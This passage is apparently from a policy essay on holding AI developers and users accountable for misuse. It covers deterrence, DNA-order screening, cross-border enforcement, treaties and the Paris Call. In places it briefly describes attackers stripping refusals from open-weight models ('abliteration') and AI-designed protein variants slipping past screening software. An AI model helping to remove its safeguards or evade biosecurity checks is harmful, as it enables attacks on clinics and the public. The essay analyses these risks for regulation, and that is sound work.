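1. The creator of a general-purpose tool can't ensure that nobody will use it for harm, any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can.
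2. If the law makes creators liable anyway, only big businesses with large legal teams will be able to create such tools.
3. It would be bad if only big businesses could create them.
4. The potential for harm is greatest in certain applications, such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.
5. So the law should regulate those applications, which would hold people accountable for harmful uses and let the technology advance.

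Howard does not state the third premise, but his argument needs it. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that its safety depends on how it is used.

The shelter's email shows why no developer can guarantee harmless use, but few laws require that guarantee. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes requires reasonable safeguards, and SB 53 requires a company to publish its precautions and keep to them. The comparison with a calculator fits downloaded models better than hosted ones, because the developer of a hosted model, unlike a calculator's maker, can often see users' requests and close their accounts.

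The worry about big businesses was reasonable for a broad liability rule, since a small company can't pay for other people's crimes. It applies much less to the state laws that followed, because their main duties apply only once a developer has half a billion dollars in revenue. The drawback of this exemption is that it would also cover a small company that publishes a very dangerous model.

Howard's strongest point is that regulators should look at applications. A hospital regulator can find out whether doctors check a dosing tool's advice, and it knows far better than a model developer which doses are dangerous. McDermid and colleagues make the same point about care homes and factories. But such rules work because hospitals can be found and have licences and reputations to lose. The rules address unfit use well, but they do much less to stop criminals, who won't register their high-risk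 applications.

### When punishing the user is not enough

For criminals, a law on use has to rely mostly on the threat of punishment. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, *S* the cost of the punishment to the offender and *G* the gain from the crime, an offender who thinks only about money will be deterred when

*q* × *S* > *G*.

Suppose a scam brings in $20,000 and the scammer considers prison as bad as losing $500,000. With a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is only $5,000, so the scam pays. The police would have to raise the chance above 4% to deter it. That is hard to do when the scammer lives in a country that doesn't cooperate, and the chance is close to zero for hackers who work for their own government, like the group Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

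Society can live with a law that fails to deter some scams, but some harms, such as the release of an engineered virus, are so large that no punishment afterwards would be an adequate response. The case for regulating developers is strongest for these harms. Some offenders of this kind may not care whether they survive, so the threat of punishment may not deter them. An AI agent can also attack many computers before an investigator can get a warrant, so a rule that takes effect only after the first victim complains would be too late to protect the others.

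If the law can't reach the offender and the harm can't be undone, the law has to act before the harm occurs, through someone it can reach. Frontier developers are obvious candidates because there are only a few of them and each knows its own model best.

This argument justifies less than some of its supporters want. It covers only a few catastrophic harms, so it doesn't justify holding developers responsible for ordinary fraud. It also depends on the developer's precautions making a difference, but a law in California can't do much about weights published in China. Its supporters also need to consider who else could stop the harm, since the developer may not be the best placed to do so.

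### Checks on payments and DNA orders

Many outputs can't do harm until someone uses them to obtain something else, such as a payment in a scam or genetic material for an engineered virus. A check at that stage doesn't depend on which model, if any, produced the output.

The fraudster in the shelter example needs donors to send money to the wrong account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a customer enters for a transfer with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if they differ. A donor who entered the shelter's name would see that the account belonged to someone else. The bank doesn't need to know anything about the email to make this check, which relies on the account holder's name, a fact that neither the model nor its filters could have had access to. A fraudster can still open an account under a similar name, and some donors will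 ignore the warning.

DNA orders are a more important case because the possible harm is much greater. Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. They send a company a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the molecule and mails it to them. Someone who wanted to use a model's advice to make a virus might well have to place such an order.

#### What companies check

A company that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist looks at what the gene does and whether it is also common in harmless organisms. The company also verifies the customer's identity and, for a worrying sequence, asks for evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as an approved project at a known laboratory. The company therefore has more information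 than a model usually has, since it knows exactly what the customer wants, where the parcel is going and often who will be responsible for it.

The minimum length of DNA that companies should screen also matters, because a buyer can join shorter pieces together. US guidance from 2010 covered orders of 200 letters or more, and a 2023 revision recommended lowering the threshold to 50 by October 2026. Shorter sequences are more likely to match harmless DNA by chance, so a lower threshold leads to more false alarms and makes screening more expensive.

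#### Who has to check

Much of the screening is voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members say they have about 80% of the world's capacity, requires its members to screen. At the end of 2025 the United States still had no general law requiring companies to screen. A 2024 White House framework tried instead to make scientists with federal grants buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

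The UK published screening guidance in October 2024 but did not make it compulsory. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement in the EU.

Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage because they pay for software and specialists and sometimes turn customers away, while a competitor that skips the checks can deliver faster and charge less. A buyer with something to hide will look for that competitor. This is a good reason to make screening compulsory, and the burden would fall on an industry that already knows how to do it.

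#### Where screening fails

Companies that screen DNA orders can still miss dangerous sequences. In an experiment described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. The researchers had told the FBI in advance, and the fragments were harmless by themselves. The orders came from an organisation that looked legitimate, which may have reassured some suppliers. Even so, the result suggests that a determined buyer could have obtained the fragments from most suppliers.

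AI has created another weakness in screening software, which looks for sequences that resemble known dangers. AI tools for designing proteins can propose versions that look different but might work in the same way. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that they had used such tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers. Existing screening software missed many of them, though nobody knows how many of those would have worked. The researchers helped the software's makers develop an update, after which the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The fix was quick by the standards of regulation, but it depended on researchers finding the weakness first.

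A buyer can also divide an order among several companies, none of which sees the whole. Companies could detect this by comparing orders, but they have commercial secrets and customers who expect privacy. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench create a similar problem, because their owners no longer need to order DNA from a company. The manufacturer would have to build the check into the machine and keep the database up to date.

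Most of these gaps are easier to close than the gap in a model's knowledge of its user. Governments can identify and inspect DNA suppliers, and a stronger rule would apply equally to customers who used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Hacking has no equivalent checkpoint, because an attacker who already has a computer may not need to buy anything or move any money before doing damage. The closest thing to one is the target's own security, like the changed passwords at the Monterrey water utility, but no single regulator can inspect the millions of organisations involved.

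## What countries would have to agree on

A national regulator can inspect a DNA supplier or fine a developer, but only within its own country. Suppose a company in country A publishes an open-weight model. Someone in B downloads it, removes its refusals and uses it to break into the computers of a clinic in C. The attacker encrypts the clinic's records, and the clinic pays a $200,000 ransom to get them back. Before the records are restored, a nurse who can't see a patient's allergies gives the patient a drug that causes a lasting injury. All three countries have laws against hacking, but the attacker may never face a court and the patient may get no compensation.

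### Where the case breaks down

Police in C can trace the attack to a rented server in B, but they have no authority to search it or to make its owner name the customer. The developer in A can't name the attacker either, since anyone can download its model. Internet companies often delete connection logs after a few weeks or months, so someone in B has to save them quickly.

C can formally ask B to collect the evidence and hand it over, a process known as mutual legal assistance. Requests pass through ministries and courts in both countries. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the average wait for evidence from the United States at about ten months. B may refuse because the act isn't a crime there or the attacker works for B's own government. Even if B's police find the attacker, many countries don't extradite their own citizens.

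The patient can sue the attacker in C, where she was injured, but the attacker will probably ignore the case. She could also sue the developer for publishing a dangerous model without reasonable safeguards, but C's courts would first have to decide whether they have authority over a foreign company that may never have done business there. They would then have to choose which country's law applies, which could determine the outcome if C has strict liability and A requires proof of carelessness. The documents that show what the developer knew about its model's hacking capabilities are in A.

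Suppose she wins $3 million anyway. A judgment lets officials seize property only in the country whose court issued it. If neither defendant owns anything in C, she has to persuade a court in A or B to recognise the judgment, and without a treaty each country applies its own rules.

### What an agreement would need

To fix these failures, and to prevent some of the attacks in the first place, the three countries would have to agree on six things:

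1. A common list of forbidden uses. B will usually help C's police only if both countries treat the act as a crime. The list has to name acts, such as breaking into a computer, because the same text can serve an honest purpose and a criminal one.
2. Minimum duties before release. Nobody can recall published weights, so A has to require tests and safeguards beforehand. Testers should also try a version of the model without its refusals, since that is what the attacker in B used.
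3. Exchange of incident and abuse reports. If the attacker hit a clinic in another country a week earlier, a warning could have reached C in time.
4. Help with evidence that is fast enough to save the logs.
5. Recognition of foreign judgments, so that the patient can collect her money where the defendants keep theirs.
6. Some check on compliance. A earns money and influence from its developers while C suffers the harm, so C needs a way to find out whether A enforces its own rules.

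### What a few willing countries can do

Any two countries can agree to help each other with evidence and recognize each other's judgments, and such an agreement becomes more useful as more countries join. If a fraction *p* of the world's countries join, and attackers, victims and developers are spread evenly among all countries, the agreement covers both countries in about *p*² of two-country cases and all three in about *p*³ of three-country cases like the clinic's. With 80 of the UN's 193 members, *p* is 0.41, so the agreement would cover every country involved in about 17% of two-country cases and 7% of three-country cases.

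Real crime isn't spread evenly across countries, so a treaty's true coverage depends on which ones join. A treaty is more useful than these percentages suggest if it includes the countries where the big internet companies keep their records, and less useful if the countries that shelter hackers stay out.

Sharing incident reports is useful even if only a few countries agree to do it. When one participating country reports an attack, a hospital in another can close the same security hole, whether or not the attacker's government takes part.

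Duties that apply before release are much easier to undermine. Suppose ten countries have developers that can build a model with dangerous hacking skills, and nine of them forbid publishing such models. If a developer in the tenth publishes one, criminals in all ten can download it. The nine countries have only delayed the criminals' access, and their own developers have lost users to a competitor.

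The United States and China matter far more to an agreement than other countries do. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the world's capacity to train advanced models. China's 15% understates its importance, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and the attacker in B needs only one of them.

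A group of rich countries can put some pressure on foreign developers that want customers there, as the EU does by applying its AI Act to foreign companies that sell in its market. A developer that gives its model away can exclude the EU in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4, but someone elsewhere can still use the model to attack a clinic in the EU.

### Treaties on cybercrime and court judgments

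The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, comes closest to solving the investigators' problem. About 80 countries belong to it, including the United States but not China or Russia. Members must criminalize hacking, computer fraud and child sexual abuse material. They must also keep a contact point open day and night and, when another member asks them to save data, keep it for at least 60 days to give that member time to send a formal request. If B and C were both members, C's police would have a good chance of saving the logs.

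The convention also generally requires members to punish people who sell or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if they intend someone to use it for that. A general-purpose model falls outside this rule, but a copy that somebody has stripped of its refusals, trained further on hacking and advertised to criminals might well fall within it. Because the rule depends on purpose, it protects honest developers but also requires prosecutors to prove what the seller intended.

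A member can refuse to help if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty or security. A government whose own agents did the hacking will presumably refuse.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would extend similar help to many more countries. It includes what the United Nations describes as the first global 24/7 network for starting cooperation. It also covers electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so it could help with a large fraud that used an AI-written email.

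The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it, according to the United Nations. China and Russia signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. An encyclopedia article, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, listed 74 signatories in March 2026 but only one ratification, by Qatar. Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime* reported that Viet Nam was the third country to ratify, which left the convention 37 ratifications short of the number required.

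The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 helps people collect payment when a court in one country has ruled against someone in another. Its members include the EU (apart from Denmark), the UK and Ukraine. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China is not a member. Even if A, B and C all joined, its help to the patient would be limited. When the parties have no contract, the convention covers judgments for death, physical injury and damage to physical property, but only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court sits. The attacker acted in B and the developer in A, so a judgment from C would not qualify under this rule. A judgment for the clinic's ransom would not qualify under it in any country, because the ransom was a purely financial loss.

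A judgment qualifies under the convention if it comes from the country where the defendant lives. The patient would therefore do best to sue the developer in its home country, A, but a developer usually has money at home, so she would hardly need the convention to collect. The convention also excludes defamation and privacy claims, which probably rules out many suits over fake intimate images.

Most American states have laws on recognising foreign money judgments, so a developer in California couldn't simply ignore a judgment from a court in C. But a California judge would ask whether C had a fair basis for claiming authority over a developer that had only put a file on the internet.

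### Agreements about AI itself

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it by October 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council member states. The EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

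The convention binds governments more firmly than companies. Members must apply its rules to public authorities, but for private companies they may choose "other appropriate measures". Norway declared that it would apply the rules to companies directly. The EU said it would apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine said it would take other measures. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and members don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security, as long as that work respects international law. It therefore wouldn't have affected the US Department of War's demand for a lawful-use clause. It also wouldn't help C's police get their logs.

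The other agreements about AI aren't binding. Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, developers volunteer to answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Outsiders can compare the answers, but the framework has no inspectors to check them. The G7 updated it in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' statements in June didn't mention it.

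The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership, with all 193 member states able to take part in its first session in Geneva in July 2026. A scientific panel of 40 experts provides a shared source of evidence, and its co-chairs deliberately make no policy recommendations. The Dialogue covers civilian AI and produces no binding rules. Its mandate covers only one more meeting, in May 2027.

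#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, for nine governments, and omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement.

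The text addresses several of the problems in the clinic's case, but mostly in noncommittal language. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but an injury to one patient would not qualify. Developers "acknowledge the risk" of abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the internal pattern linked to a model's refusals, but they do not promise any particular defence. They do commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, which excludes copies of published weights. The signatories will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incident reports would help.

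They go further on testing, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. This would let a small country learn from tests it can't afford to run. The version on the Dutch government's site adds verification to the urgent priorities but creates no body to carry it out.

Many more governments supported a narrower French declaration on protecting children from AI. Dozens of countries signed it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). In June the G7 leaders also committed to coordinated action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and both cybercrime treaties cover such material. A common list of forbidden uses could start with this material, then add hacking and fraud, which the treaties also cover.

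| Instrument | Who takes part | Binding? | What it offers | Security exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | About 80 countries, including the US but not China | Yes, in force | Common crimes, help with evidence | Members can refuse requests that threaten their security |
| UN cybercrime convention | 74 signatories in March 2026, including China but not the US | Only after 40 ratifications | Common crimes, help with evidence | Members can refuse requests that threaten their security |
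| Hague Judgments Convention | The EU, the UK, Ukraine and a few others | Yes, in force | Recognition of some judgments | Excludes armed forces and law enforcement |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, including the US but not China | Only after five ratifications | Duties to manage risks and offer remedies | Excludes defence; exempts national security |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | No | Public reports on risk management | None needed, since reporting is voluntary |
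| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | No | Discussion and shared evidence | Deals only with civilian AI |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | No | Promises on testing and incident reports | None stated |

The binding treaties therefore help investigators more than victims. None sets detailed duties for a developer to meet before it publishes model weights, and none provides an outside check on whether a country makes its developers comply.

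### What the chemical weapons ban can teach

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how countries can control things that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Its 193 members promise never to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, chlorine isn't on the convention's lists of monitored chemicals and water companies use it every day, but it counts as a chemical weapon if an army drops it on a town.

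Purpose is hard to see, so the convention also relies on things that inspectors can measure. Governments declare how much of certain listed chemicals their industries make and use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors. They can compare the stock they find with a simple sum:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − use − exports.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 20 tonnes of a listed chemical, makes 100, imports none, uses 35 and exports 70. It should have 15 tonnes left. If inspectors find only 12, its operator has to explain what happened to the other 3.

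The definition by purpose carries over well to AI. Countries could forbid anyone to use a model or its output to attack a hospital, without deciding which models or outputs are dangerous in themselves. They could also copy the duty to criminalize forbidden acts by a member's citizens abroad and by anyone on its territory, which would cover the attacker in B. The convention restricts trade in many listed chemicals with non-members, which gives countries a reason to join. It also binds members' own armies, unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention.

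Inspectors can't account for model weights by tracking quantities, as they do with chemicals, because copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. Quantity also doesn't reveal the purpose of an output. A farm would have no plausible need for 500 tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient, but a single copy of an attack program is as useful as a thousand. In 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, but nobody could confirm that every copy of a published model had been destroyed.

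Inspectors could check more before a model's release than after it. Training an advanced model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, and inspectors could test the finished model before its developer published it. Changing a published model takes far less computing power, so inspectors would probably never find the computer on which the attacker in B removed the refusals.

The chemical ban also has problems that an AI agreement would inherit. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for several chlorine and sarin attacks. Members can demand surprise inspections of one another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. They first expanded the list of the most restricted chemicals in 2019, after an attack in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent the list hadn't covered. That was 22 years after the convention took effect, and a list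 that took so long to expand would be useless for AI. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied several security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that an AI agreement needs verification, enforcement, incentives to take part and ways to adapt to rapid technical change.

The OPCW couldn't simply take on the job either. It reported in March 2026 on how AI tools might make harmful chemicals easier to design, but Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* points out that the OPCW can't make a private company in San Francisco submit its test results for review. The American government could require this by law and pass the results to the OPCW, which is how most inspection treaties reach private companies.

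### What export rules can teach

Like model developers, exporters of dual-use goods have to judge what a distant customer will do. Governments list sensitive items that can be exported only with a licence. Before granting one, they often require an end-user undertaking, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what, and promises not to pass them on without permission. The undertaking resembles a usage policy, except that a state enforces it. The government can punish an exporter who ignores signs that the buyer is lying, and it can block further exports to a buyer who breaks the promise.

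No list can include everything that might help a weapons programme, so the United States and the EU also have catch-all clauses. An exporter needs a licence to sell even an ordinary, unlisted pump if it knows the pump is meant for a chemical weapons plant, or if the government has warned it about the buyer.

A catch-all clause would suit hosted models quite well. A developer could serve foreign chemists as usual, but would have to stop serving an account once its own monitoring or a government warning linked the account to a weapons programme. Nobody would have to classify every output as safe or dangerous. The clause would also make some of developers' voluntary vetting a legal duty, and countries could share the names of customers who had lied.

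The clause is nearly useless for published weights, because the developer doesn't know who downloads them. American export rules also exempt most software and technology that is already public. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the rule exempted published weights. In May, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

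Model outputs are even harder to control. Customs officers can open a crate, but they can't examine every email that crosses a border, and they would learn little if they did, since a fraudulent charity appeal looks like an honest one. Even physical goods often escape the rules, although traders have to buy each item and can't simply copy it as they could a text. Investigators have found Western computer chips in Russian missiles, for example, after traders evaded export bans by reselling them through other countries.

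Countries have already had difficulty defining which hacking tools to control. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export control lists, added certain software for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered information they exchange to repair flaws. In 2017, the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. China isn't a member, and each member decides for itself which export licences to grant.

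### What governments want

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for the most. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called on countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build these systems must be accountable.

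Guterres's proposals cover shared duties, incident reports and some form of check. They include little on evidence or foreign judgments, though in July he said that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology" (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The timetable looks very ambitious. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to take over the work, and the Global Dialogue has only one session scheduled before the deadline.

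The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September rely mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The administration cooperates with other countries on AI, but mostly on economic growth and supplies. It signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach with 34 other countries and leads Pax Silica, a partnership on computer chips and minerals.

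China supports international cooperation and is building an institution to shape it. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. According to an analysis by Just Security, China's strategy is to present itself as a champion of multilateralism, in opposition to American export controls. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* adds that China uses the word "sovereignty" to defend state control. China may therefore be more willing to accept common principles than to admit foreign inspectors.

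Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May meeting between the American and Chinese presidents with framing AI issues more pragmatically. But the two countries' later dispute over distillation shows that they disagree even about whether breaking an American company's terms of use is a wrong that governments should act on.

The EU goes furthest in binding companies by law. It has ratified the Council of Europe's convention and told the UN meeting in Geneva that the world needs an independent scientific baseline and should avoid a race to the bottom. But it has postponed some of its own rules and joined Pax Silica, so it shares some of Washington's economic aims.

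*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a Finnish and Norwegian appeal from September, asks for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models pass certain capability thresholds. The first list of signatories included 22 leaders, among them European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, but neither the United States nor China was on it.

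Supporters of common rules disagree about whether the rules need such an institution. By October, when more than 30 countries had signed, Komaitis had called the testing and reporting proposals essential but questioned the new body in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026). He would rather strengthen many centres of expertise and connect them, like the organisations that run the internet, so that governments don't depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. Klein and Patrick expect several overlapping institutions in any case in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A network could handle testing and incident reports well but would be less suited to deciding whether a powerful member had broken its promises.

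Many poorer countries are more concerned with building AI capacity. In the consultations before the UN meeting, governments ranked help with this first, while most other groups put safety first. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of computing power. Rich countries could offer such help to countries that join a safety agreement, much as the chemical weapons ban gives its members better access to trade.

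### The case against a global agreement

A common list can include only what governments agree to forbid, and they disagree most about speech. Some countries prosecute jokes about a president that others protect. A 2010 US law stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech standards. The US is unlikely to accept a treaty that would make an American developer filter whatever another government calls false information.

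A treaty can also help governments find their critics. The article on the UN cybercrime convention notes the objection that the convention leaves each country, including those with records of abuse, to decide how to protect human rights. A government could make criticism of its leader punishable by five years in prison, then ask another member country for a critic's conversations with a chatbot. That country can refuse to help with political persecution, but a small country that depends on the one asking might not dare. Requiring countries to help only with a short list of crimes, such as hacking and child abuse, would remove much of this danger, but the negotiators chose a broader rule because a short list would leave out some serious crimes.

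A country that leads in AI could also lose part of its advantage by accepting limits that its rivals ignore. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This makes the chemical weapons ban a less encouraging precedent, because armies that gave up poison gas still had bombs and missiles. But this objection applies to limits on what countries may develop. Saving a criminal's connection logs for another country's police does not reduce a country's military strength.

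Weak verification makes the fear of cheating worse. A government considering a secret violation weighs its gain against the risk of getting caught, which would lead the others to stop complying too. If that loss would be five times the gain, the others need a better than 20% chance of detecting the violation to deter it. Imperfect inspection could therefore be good enough for rules that give violators only a small advantage. If a government believes that cheating would bring it a lasting military lead, the gain may be larger than any loss the others could impose, and even perfect detection wouldn't deter it.

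Opinions differ on how well governments could detect violations. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* warns that some problems of verification may have no technical solution. Both could be right about different activities. An auditor with access to a developer's offices and computers can check whether the developer ran the required tests, but not what strangers do with a model after downloading it.

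*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that even the most effective agreements have exceptions and violators, and that partly successful ones can still reduce harm. For the clinic, an agreement that saved the logs but couldn't stop the model's publication would improve the chance of catching the attacker before the next attack.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on the most dangerous technology, a much more radical idea from the early nuclear age. Monitoring a monopoly would be less intrusive than monitoring many competing countries, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty. The United States and China would have to give up far more than under any agreement now on offer, and the monopoly couldn't take back a model that an attacker had already downloaded.
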